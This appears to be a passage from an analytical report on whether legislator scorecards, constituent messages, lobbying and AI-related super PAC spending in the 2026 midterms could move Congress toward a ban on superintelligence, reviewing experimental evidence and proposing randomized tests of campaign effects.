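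Individual trials did find some effects. In one Ugandan trial, text messages about irregularities in local budgets changed how people said they had voted for district councillors, but not for council heads. Misused money may matter more to voters than a poor attendance record. But one or two positive results are likely to appear by chance when researchers run several trials and look at several kinds of election.

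Dunning's trials are better evidence about last-minute information than about scorecards that come out years before an election. Grossman and Michelitch argue that early publication matters because it gives politicians time to improve and potential challengers time to organise. An early scorecard could therefore influence a politician even if most voters had forgotten the grade by election day.

### When a scorecard is likeliest to work

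Competitive seats are the best place to start with scorecards, but Grossman and Michelitch's study defined "competitive" broadly, as the half of seats with the closest results, where the winner had led by less than about 22 percentage points. American analysts would call many of those seats safe. Most House members have more to fear from a primary than from the other party, so a scorecard aimed at them would have to matter to primary voters, who are far fewer.

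Voters also need to know what the group stands for, or have somebody to tell them, and legislators need to know that it can help or hurt them. Legislators can fear a group even if few voters know it. Heritage Action frightened Republicans mainly through its activists and allies, not because the average voter had heard of it. A new AI group might do better to let an organisation that legislators already respect publish its scores than to publish them under its own name.

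Obscure votes may be easier to influence than famous ones. *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (2024) analyzed 666 House votes from 2005 to 2018 and found that representatives were more likely to vote against their constituents' wishes when they had received more money from groups on the other side. The link was stronger when events such as natural disasters distracted the news media. The study looked at donations, but scorecards might also have more effect on votes that get little attention, because party leaders may not care about an obscure amendment and the legislator may have no firm opinion on it. However, low attention also helps the campaigners' opponents, and the AI industry has far more money than the campaigners do.

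Grossman and Michelitch list six conditions that make a publicity scheme more likely to improve politicians' behaviour. The table applies them to a scorecard from a group that wants to stop superintelligence.

| Condition | Would the AI scorecard meet it? |
|---|---|
| Politicians and voters trust the group to be impartial | Probably not, since it campaigns for one side |
| Voters care about what the scorecard measures | Partly, because many favour safeguards but may care more about other issues |
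| Voters can tell a good record from a bad one | Yes for sponsoring a ban, less clearly for a letter grade based on statements |
| Politicians expect many voters to use the grades | Doubtful, except where a rival or a well-funded group advertises them |
| Politicians and voters both know that grading is taking place | Easy to arrange for politicians, expensive for voters |
| The grades come out well before the election | Yes, if the group publishes them in 2027 for the 2028 election |

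The group can control the timing, choose a simple measure, and make sure legislators know about the scorecard. It has much less control over whether anyone trusts the grades or votes based on them.

### How far the findings carry over to AI

Many legislators have not yet taken a firm position on AI, unlike on most subjects for which groups grade Congress. On abortion or taxes, for example, most members have long records and a party line to follow. A scorecard should therefore have more influence on AI votes, because a member who has never voted on superintelligence can support a safeguard without having to explain changing their mind.

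But Congress votes on AI so rarely that there may be no vote to change. For now, a scorecard could more plausibly influence which bills members cosponsor. An AI group could give credit for cosponsoring, as the Chamber of Commerce does, perhaps for a bill on audits or incident reports. A few extra cosponsors might persuade a committee chair to give the bill a hearing.

A ban on superintelligence would be a much harder test for scorecards. If Sanders and Casar's bill reached the floor, the vote would be closely watched, and the president, party leaders and some of the world's richest companies would all take sides. Many Republicans stopped worrying about Heritage Action once Trump's opinion mattered more, and Trump opposes strong regulation of AI. A less established group's score seems unlikely to persuade them to defy him. The score could matter more to Democrats, especially those facing a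 primary challenger who supports the ban.

Campaigners could find out more by running their own experiment. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, and several states have already passed AI safety laws. A group could invite all of these legislators to sign a statement on superintelligence, and tell a random half that it will soon publish the names of everyone who signs. If 10% would sign without being told this, an experiment of this size could probably detect an increase of two percentage points. Signing a statement is easier than voting for a bill, so the group would also have to track how the signatories voted on AI bills. Only some states would vote on one, which would leave far fewer legislators to compare.

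## Do messages, lobbying and campaign money move legislators?

A few messages from constituents can change how state legislators vote on a little-known bill. Experiments with lobbyists have mostly found no effect, and the best-known experiment on campaign donors measured who got a meeting, not how legislators voted. AI campaigners are now trying all three methods on Congress. More members talk about the danger of AI than a year ago, but nobody has shown how much of that increase the campaigners caused.

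### Calls and emails from constituents

In a study published in 2009, Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University tested an email campaign for a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire. Supporters of the bill emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators, who received about three emails each on average. Support for the bill was about 20 percentage points higher among these legislators than among those the campaign did not email.

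That is a very large effect for three emails. But a New Hampshire representative has only about 3,000 constituents and gets little mail, so three people writing about the same bill may be unusual.

Bergan (2015) describes a second experiment, with Rick Cole, on a 2011 bill requiring Michigan's schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm phoned constituents, explained the bill and offered to put them straight through to their legislator's office. A lottery decided whether each legislator would get about 22, 33 or 65 of these calls, or none. Legislators in the groups that got calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Michigan has 148 legislators, so calls to all of them might have gained the bill as many as 18 votes.

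More calls to a legislator had no detectable extra effect. This suggests that a campaign with 65 willing callers should spread them over three legislators rather than send them all to one, although the experiment was too small to confirm this. Few people were following the anti-bullying bill, and neither party had a firm position on it. Bergan expects calls to have weaker effects on issues that get more publicity or divide the parties more clearly.

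People who work in state capitols are more skeptical of email campaigns. *Turning Out the Grassroots*, based on interviews with 21 environmental activists, lobbyists and legislative staff and 22 interns, concludes that these campaigns are modestly effective only under rare conditions, and that personal contact still matters. Interviews can't measure an effect on votes as an experiment can, but these cover far more than two bills.

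### Telling legislators what their voters think

Legislators know that the people who call them are not a representative sample of their district. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested the effect of more representative information in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011). They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals before a special session in 2008, then sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

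The effect could help or hurt a proposal, because legislators whose voters disliked it had a new reason to oppose it. A campaign that tried this with a superintelligence ban would risk losing votes in districts where the ban was unpopular. The New Mexico survey reached about 150 people for each state House district, and a campaign would need about 65,000 interviews to do the same for every congressional district.

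### What lobbyists and donors get

Lobbyists often try to persuade legislators with facts about a bill. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether this works in four experiments with real lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, and found no effect in any experiment.

The first took place in the lower house of a south-eastern state. A disabled veteran who was well known in the legislature briefed randomly chosen members in person on bills to help veterans. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, but they were no more likely to cosponsor the bills. Briefings with the same information from a member of the legislature's own staff raised cosponsorship among other legislators by about 4 percentage points, after adjustment for differences between the bills.

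The other three experiments each covered about 200 legislators in a north-eastern state. Lobbyists for colleges emailed them about education funding and asked them to support it on Twitter. In the last experiment, nobody in either group posted anything. Legislators who got the research briefing in two successive years supported the funding 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for those who never got the briefing.

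Camp and colleagues also review two other experiments. In one, a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, lobbying legislators' staff raised the legislators' public support for an education budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner instead of making the case at the capitol.

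Research on Congress also points to small effects. *Lobbying and Legislative Representation* (Serlin and You, 2025) combines roll-call votes with constituent surveys on the environment, healthcare, immigration and trade. It estimates that lobbying moves votes a little, usually towards what the district already wants, because conservative groups tend to lobby members from conservative districts. Lobbyists don't have to disclose which members they meet, so Serlin and You inferred the contacts from lobbyists' campaign donations, which makes their estimate less reliable than one from an experiment.

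Donors get better access. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported in 2016 on a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All the prospective visitors had donated to campaigns, but the group told only a random selection of offices about the donations. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as in the others. The member of Congress or chief of staff took part in 12.5% of cases when the group identified the visitors as donors, compared with 2.4% when it called them constituents.

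Most offices in both groups still didn't offer anyone that senior, and the experiment didn't track votes. Access could matter a great deal to a campaign that struggles mainly to get legislators to listen to an unfamiliar argument. But it will matter less if legislators treat the visitors as they treated the lobbyists in the four state trials.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What legislators received | Outcome | Effect |
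|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | About three constituent emails | Vote on a bill | 20 points higher support |
| Michigan | 22 to 65 constituent calls | Final vote on a bill | 11–12 points higher support |
| New Mexico | A poll of their own district | Match between vote and district opinion | Much closer match |
| Congress | A meeting request that mentioned donations | Presence of senior officials | Three to four times as often |
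| South-eastern state | A briefing from an advocate | Cosponsorship | None detected |
| South-eastern state | The same briefing from legislative staff | Cosponsorship | About 4 points higher |
| North-eastern state, three trials | Emails from lobbyists | Support on Twitter | None detected |

The most likely explanation is that legislators learn something about the next election from constituents and district polls, but not from a lobbyist's fact sheet. They also have good reason to discount facts from someone paid to win. The veterans' experiment supports this, since the same facts worked when they came from a neutral source.

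The trials also measured different outcomes. A small push may be enough to change a floor vote because a legislator has to vote one way or the other, whereas posting on Twitter is optional and few legislators did it for anyone. A lobbyist might also have changed a bill's wording in committee months earlier, which none of these trials would have detected.

All the trials are small. The New Hampshire and Michigan experiments each covered a single bill, and their true effects could be much smaller than the estimates. Camp and colleagues point out that party leaders, the press, lobbyists and voters cannot all have large, independent effects on the same decision, so legislators must ignore most of these pressures most of the time.

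### ControlAI's briefings and messages

ControlAI says that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and congressional staff and helped people send over 195,000 messages to their elected officials. It asks for laws that prohibit superintelligence, but does not support data centre moratoriums like the one in Sanders's earlier bill.

These numbers measure ControlAI's effort. If everyone it briefed was a member, it reached nearly a fifth of Congress, but if most were staff, it reached far fewer members. Its account of the American campaign does not give the number of legislators who came to support a prohibition afterwards.

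The messages are probably spread too thinly to have the effect seen in Michigan. Divided equally among the 535 members of Congress, 195,000 messages would be about 364 each, or seven a week over a year. Congressional offices were already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. To match New Hampshire's three emails for every 3,000 constituents, each House member would need to receive about 760, all about one bill and shortly before the vote. ControlAI's supporters have sent enough messages to reach that number for about 250 members, but there has been no vote for them to influence.

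The wording of appeals also matters. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes a test in which a campaign emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Warnings about threats to readers' health or food supply made them more favourable to climate action, but cut the number who signed a petition by 13% and 15%. Telling people that AI could kill them might likewise persuade them of the danger while making them less willing to act. In another experiment that Magee reports, 3.7% of a health group's members signed a pledge after a standard email, but 11% did when the email repeated their own earlier words.

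ControlAI has achieved more in Britain, where 100 or more parliamentarians have publicly backed its call for binding rules. But even if all of them sit at Westminster, they make up only about 7% of the members of the two houses, and the rules they asked for are much weaker than a ban.

### Guardrails Action's threat

Other campaigners have tried threats. On 7 October 2026 a group called Guardrails Action published a letter demanding that candidates commit to AI safety regulations or face "active, mobilized opposition", according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026).

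On the same day as the threat, the similarly named Guardrails Alliance announced that it would spend $1.2 million against three House candidates whom the AI industry had supported. Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give the money to a candidate's own campaign. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) names the targets as two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and a California Democrat, Jimmy Gomez. Targeting candidates from both parties made it harder for either party to dismiss the group as an arm of the other.

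All three races were still too close to call the morning after the election. Whatever the final counts, three close races can't show whether the spending mattered. A letter sent four weeks before polling day also gave candidates little time to do more than make a promise. And the demand was for regulation, so a candidate could meet it and still oppose a ban on superintelligence.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

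Two much larger networks dominated political spending on AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and federal law to override state AI laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Neither network campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

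AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The table lists the races where AI groups were most prominent or directly opposed each other, with figures from Stan and *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
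| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost to Annie Andrews |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost to Don Davis |
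| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost to Shomari Figures |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican). Guardrails Alliance: part of its $1.2 million against him | Too close to call on 4 November |

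The sums vary between trackers. White, for example, counts nearly $4.1 million for Graham. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives $21.3 million for both sides of the Bores race, about $2 million less than the figures in the table.

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, so Leading the Future could present his defeat as a warning to other legislators. But Lasher, who won, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's network helped defeat Bores without getting an opponent of AI laws elected. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice the $8 million spent against him, and he still lost. The spending could discourage a legislator from sponsoring a safety bill, or encourage one who hopes for similar support.

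After that primary, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but that by late October only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after pressure from tech workers. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

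In South Carolina the money became a campaign issue. Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline", and an advertisement told voters that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign". Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reports that Graham received over three times as much from pro-AI groups as any other candidate. Industry support may therefore have lost Graham votes, though the $4.8 million could also have made the race closer.

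Groups that spend on elections often advertise how often their candidates win, but they can inflate that figure by backing favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI groups modelled themselves, which claimed a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A legislator who noticed this would have less reason to fear Fairshake.

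A low win rate can mislead too. Crypto and AI groups were on the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races that White could count the next morning, and in all nine a Democrat beat a Republican. Democrats took both chambers that night, so many of these Republicans would probably have lost whatever the AI groups did. A fairer test would compare them with Republicans in similar seats who got no AI money.

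Anger about AI seems to have helped Democrats. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with shaping key races, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. This is strong evidence of opposition to data centres but much weaker evidence of concern about superintelligence, because people can object to noise and higher electricity bills without worrying about extinction.

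### What polls say about a ban or pause

Polls find majority support for slowing or stopping advanced AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question:

- In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, had YouGov ask American voters whether they would rather slow down AI development or speed it up. Slowing down won by 72% to 8%.
- In January 2025 YouGov asked 2,344 British adults, on ControlAI's behalf, about a law against developing AI "smarter than humans". Sixty per cent supported it.

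In the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 poll of Americans, 64% wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agreed it was safe, a condition few people would reject. The British question was closer to asking about a true ban. In all three cases the sponsor wanted stricter rules, and none of the headline questions mentioned a drawback. A tougher poll would ask whether people would still support a ban if it delayed new medicines, or if China kept developing superintelligence.

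All three also came before the summer of 2026. More recent polls measure general unease. Rouhandeh cites a September CNN poll in which over 75% had fears and concerns about the growth of AI, and a Gallup poll in which seven in ten opposed data centres in their area. A legislator can't learn from either result how many constituents want a ban on superintelligence, or how many would base their vote on the issue. District polls like those in New Mexico would be more useful, especially if both supporters and opponents of a ban agreed on the wording.

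### Events or campaigns?

Members of Congress spoke about AI risk much more after the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation, but ControlAI's briefings and the super PACs' spending were also growing in those months. Anyone who simply compared statements from before and after July would attribute any effect of the news to the campaigns.

Sanders and Casar announced their ban on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't have prompted it, though the attack might have. Neither event can have influenced the British parliamentarians who joined ControlAI's campaign by the end of 2025, or the safety laws that California and New York passed that year.

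For Congress, researchers could compare members whom ControlAI had briefed before July with members it hadn't, since both groups saw the same news. Suppose the share who had warned about extinction rose from 10% before July to 40% by October among briefed members, and from 5% to 25% among the others. The 20-point rise among the others would be an estimate of the news's effect. The rise among briefed members was 10 points larger, and that difference might be due to the briefings.

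The statements that Roe collected in January 2026 could provide some of the baseline. A researcher would have to grade both those statements and the later ones by the same standard, and ControlAI would have to disclose whom it had briefed and when.

But members who agree to a briefing are probably more open to the subject than those who refuse, so they might have reacted more strongly to the news even without the briefing. Any comparison based on messages has the same problem, since people who write to Congress about AI may live where legislators already care about it.

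ControlAI could solve this by choosing at random whom to brief first. It can't brief all 535 members at once, so it could invite a random half and compare the two halves before inviting the rest. If 25% of the uninvited members spoke about extinction in the meantime, the trial could probably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points. If only half of those invited accepted, a briefing would have to change the behaviour of about 22% of attendees to produce that difference. The trial could easily miss smaller effects that a campaigner might still find worthwhile.

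Even this trial would not completely separate the effect of a briefing from the effect of events, because a statement might depend on both. A briefing in May might have no effect until an AI system breaks into a company in July, and the break-in might have less effect on a member who had never heard the argument.

### Have the statements become laws?

Legislators had introduced bills, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law to pause or prohibit superintelligence, and neither chamber had voted on the Sanders and Casar ban. The Senate's bipartisan safety talks had stalled. The most concrete federal result of the autumn was the White House accord, which was voluntary.

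The election will let Democratic leaders schedule hearings and votes from January, which Sanders and Casar could not do in a Republican Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that on 4 November Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, urged her party to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda on "day 1".

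Even if all 42 senators who Amram says take catastrophic risk seriously supported a ban, it would still be 18 votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate on a bill, and 25 short of the 67 needed to override a veto by Trump. Many of the 42 may prefer audits or a treaty. Sponsors will be collecting cosponsors from scratch in the new Congress, so within a few weeks anyone will be able to check how many of the members who gave warnings in 2026 have cosponsored a ban.
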